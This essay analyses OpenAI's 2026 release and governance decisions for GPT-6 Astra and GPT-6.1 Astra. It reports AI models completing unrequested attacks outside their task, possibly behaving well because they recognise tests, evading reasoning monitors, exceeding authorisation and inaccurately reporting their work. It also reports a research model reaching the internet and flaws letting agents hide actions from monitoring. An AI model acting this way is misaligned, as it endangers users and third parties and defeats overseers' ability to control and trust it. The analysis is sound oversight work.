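OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks. It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

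On 1 September OpenAI published results on refusals and on staying within authorised scope (doing only what the task permits). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, also studied scope. The Next Web reported its results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
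| Refused forbidden hacking requests | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI's jailbreak tests |
| Tried to go outside its task | 56% | 0% | OpenAI's simulation of very hard or impossible tasks, without the usual safeguards |
| Completed an attack outside its task that nobody had requested | 6.3% | 29.2% | AISI's simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters off |

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the time, about a fifth as often as Sol, which is a large improvement. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 36%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also had filters, account monitoring and access limits. A director would need to know how often an attacker gets past all these safeguards together, and OpenAI gave no such figure on 1 September.

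OpenAI's results on scope look even better. Astra made no attempt to go outside its task in a test based on the Hugging Face attack. In another test, it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused an action. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

A result of zero doesn't rule out risk, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100 independent runs, for example, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. A 3% failure rate could matter a great deal once customers give a model millions of tasks.

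AISI's results are much less reassuring, partly because AISI counted completed attacks, while OpenAI counted attempts. A more capable model completes more of what it tries. Suppose that Sol tried to go outside its task in 60% of AISI's runs and succeeded in about one attempt in ten, while Astra tried in 30% and nearly always succeeded. Astra would then have stayed within its task more often than Sol but still completed more than four times as many attacks.

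This can't explain the whole difference, because Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs and never tried in OpenAI's. The missing filters don't explain it either, because OpenAI also ran its scope test without the usual safeguards. Because AISI tested Astra without the released model's filters, its figure doesn't measure how often the released model would complete such an attack. But OpenAI's zero is clearly a poor guide to how Astra behaves in other settings.

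One possible explanation is that Astra recognised OpenAI's tests. Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out at the launch that the model was remarkably aware of being evaluated and might be pretending to behave well. OpenAI was still concerned about this in November, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. In a similar test, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its limits in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with about 5% for its predecessor.

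A forum post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, makes the broader objection that a developer can't draw general conclusions about a model's alignment by counting warning flags on routine tasks. That seems right for rare and serious misbehaviour, which routine tasks may never provoke. The counts are still useful for finding common faults.

OpenAI's findings on monitoring also weaken its case for release. On 1 September, it presented monitoring of Astra's written reasoning as a second layer of protection and promised to be transparent about the remaining risks. Two days later, it disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when testers told it to. That finding bears directly on the requirement that safeguards detect harmful actions rapidly, but OpenAI did not mention it when announcing that the safeguards were sufficient.

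A limited release was defensible. Astra refused far more harmful requests than the model already on sale, and OpenAI kept Astra's most dangerous abilities from most users. But limiting access does less to prevent the model from going outside its task when it works for an ordinary customer. Astra did better than Sol on that risk in OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI had not shown that Astra was safe enough.

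It is also unclear who judged the evidence. The framework gives the decision to Altman or his delegate, but OpenAI's four announcements between 7 August and 3 September do not mention him, SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Transformer's launch coverage already included an AISI finding from a setting similar to those behind the summer's incidents. A good briefer would have put that finding next to OpenAI's figure of zero and asked why they differed.

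### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation or how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

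The second fault makes the first worse. A user can undo the damage or change the instructions if an agent accurately reports that it went beyond its permission, but may never find out if the report is wrong or incomplete.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Suppose an agent has to update a sales report and can't open one of the files. A lazy agent stops, while an overeager one finds another way into the file, although somebody may have locked it deliberately. The best response is usually to ask. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and the persistence that made it more useful may also have made it more likely to exceed its authority.

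OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Version 2 of its framework covers only severe harm, and an agent can exceed its authority while falling well short of that. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, and that promise fits this case better than the framework does. The company also did not say whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the Astra already on sale or whether the standard had risen since 3 September. If the new model was no worse, directors should have asked whether the old one should stay on sale.

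OpenAI also did not name the person who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but no public information shows whether Altman made it or whether the SSC asked for it. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not say whether it was still testing the model internally. Continued internal use would itself be a risk, because the model may take actions it isn't authorized to take.

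Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI money, but having other new models to sell probably limited the loss. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price for developers. It released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and had apparently still not released GPT-6.1 Astra by mid-November. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a finished model because of its behaviour, at least when it has another model to sell.

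### Did the rules cover internal testing?

The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test in July, before anyone had to decide on a release. It did not involve Astra, but it matters here because most of OpenAI's safeguards applied later, when a model was about to reach customers.

Version 2 did cover some of what happens earlier. Besides safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, it required security controls during the development of a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI could also apply the framework to an unfinished model if its forecasts suggested a severe risk during development. The company had anticipated this kind of problem, warning in 2025 that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

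But testing a model isn't clearly "deployment", and OpenAI deliberately tests versions that rarely refuse requests. A model may therefore be most dangerous during the tests meant to reveal the danger. Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, and did not monitor all the other work in which models used tools.

OpenAI later claimed, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own tests.

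The attack also fell far below the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could have met every requirement for preventing severe harm without preventing the attack. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers released models. OpenAI applies that framework's risk process to internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. So the existing rules applied to internal testing, but were too vague to ensure that staff used the protections the company already had.

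### The second training pause

OpenAI's stricter controls failed in another case. In August the company had described network controls designed so that a single compromised component could not give a model internet access. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT Home reported. Its August stop had covered only some training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that OpenAI used the time to cut off internet access and to have teams of AI agents test its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

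OpenAI's choice to stop evaluation as well as training suggests it had learned from the July incident, when the harm arose during an evaluation. But the company announced the resumption only on 23 October, so outsiders couldn't examine the new protections first. The day before, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

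### What changed for training and internal use?

In its September guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI moved the burden of proof from release to training. The safety case for each training run would cover how staff train the model to behave, how they contain it, and how they monitor it.

Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in more detail. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

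The vetoes give safety staff more power over training than over releases, where SAG can only advise. But they are less independent than they look, because the people who hold them all work for the same company and read the same document. The guidelines would be stronger if they specified whether Altman could override a veto. The dissenting report may be more valuable than the vetoes, because it gives reviewers an objection that the training team couldn't edit out.

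Other parts of the procedure depend less on anyone's courage. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training must pause automatically, whereas in August OpenAI only expected the teams to pause it. Staff must also have a plan for immediately stopping every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Internal oversight bodies such as the SSC can read the safety cases, and auditors must have enough access to verify them. Directors who ask can therefore see the safety case for a training run long before they hear about a launch.

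When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and working on a framework to formalize them. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases along with its reviews between stages. It had already used a "blocking" alignment evaluation for Astra, meaning staff could not begin using the model internally until it passed.

These reviews would catch some problems that a release review would find too late. But a review before internal use would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened in testing, before a model normally reaches that review. During testing, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring.

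The September guidelines leave a similar gap because they require a safety case for training runs but not for evaluations, where the July attack arose. Evaluations should now be safer, since OpenAI has extended its monitoring to those in which its more capable models use tools, and its research models no longer have live internet access. OpenAI could also close the gap in its rules by requiring a short safety case before any test in which staff give a capable model tools and switch off its usual safeguards.
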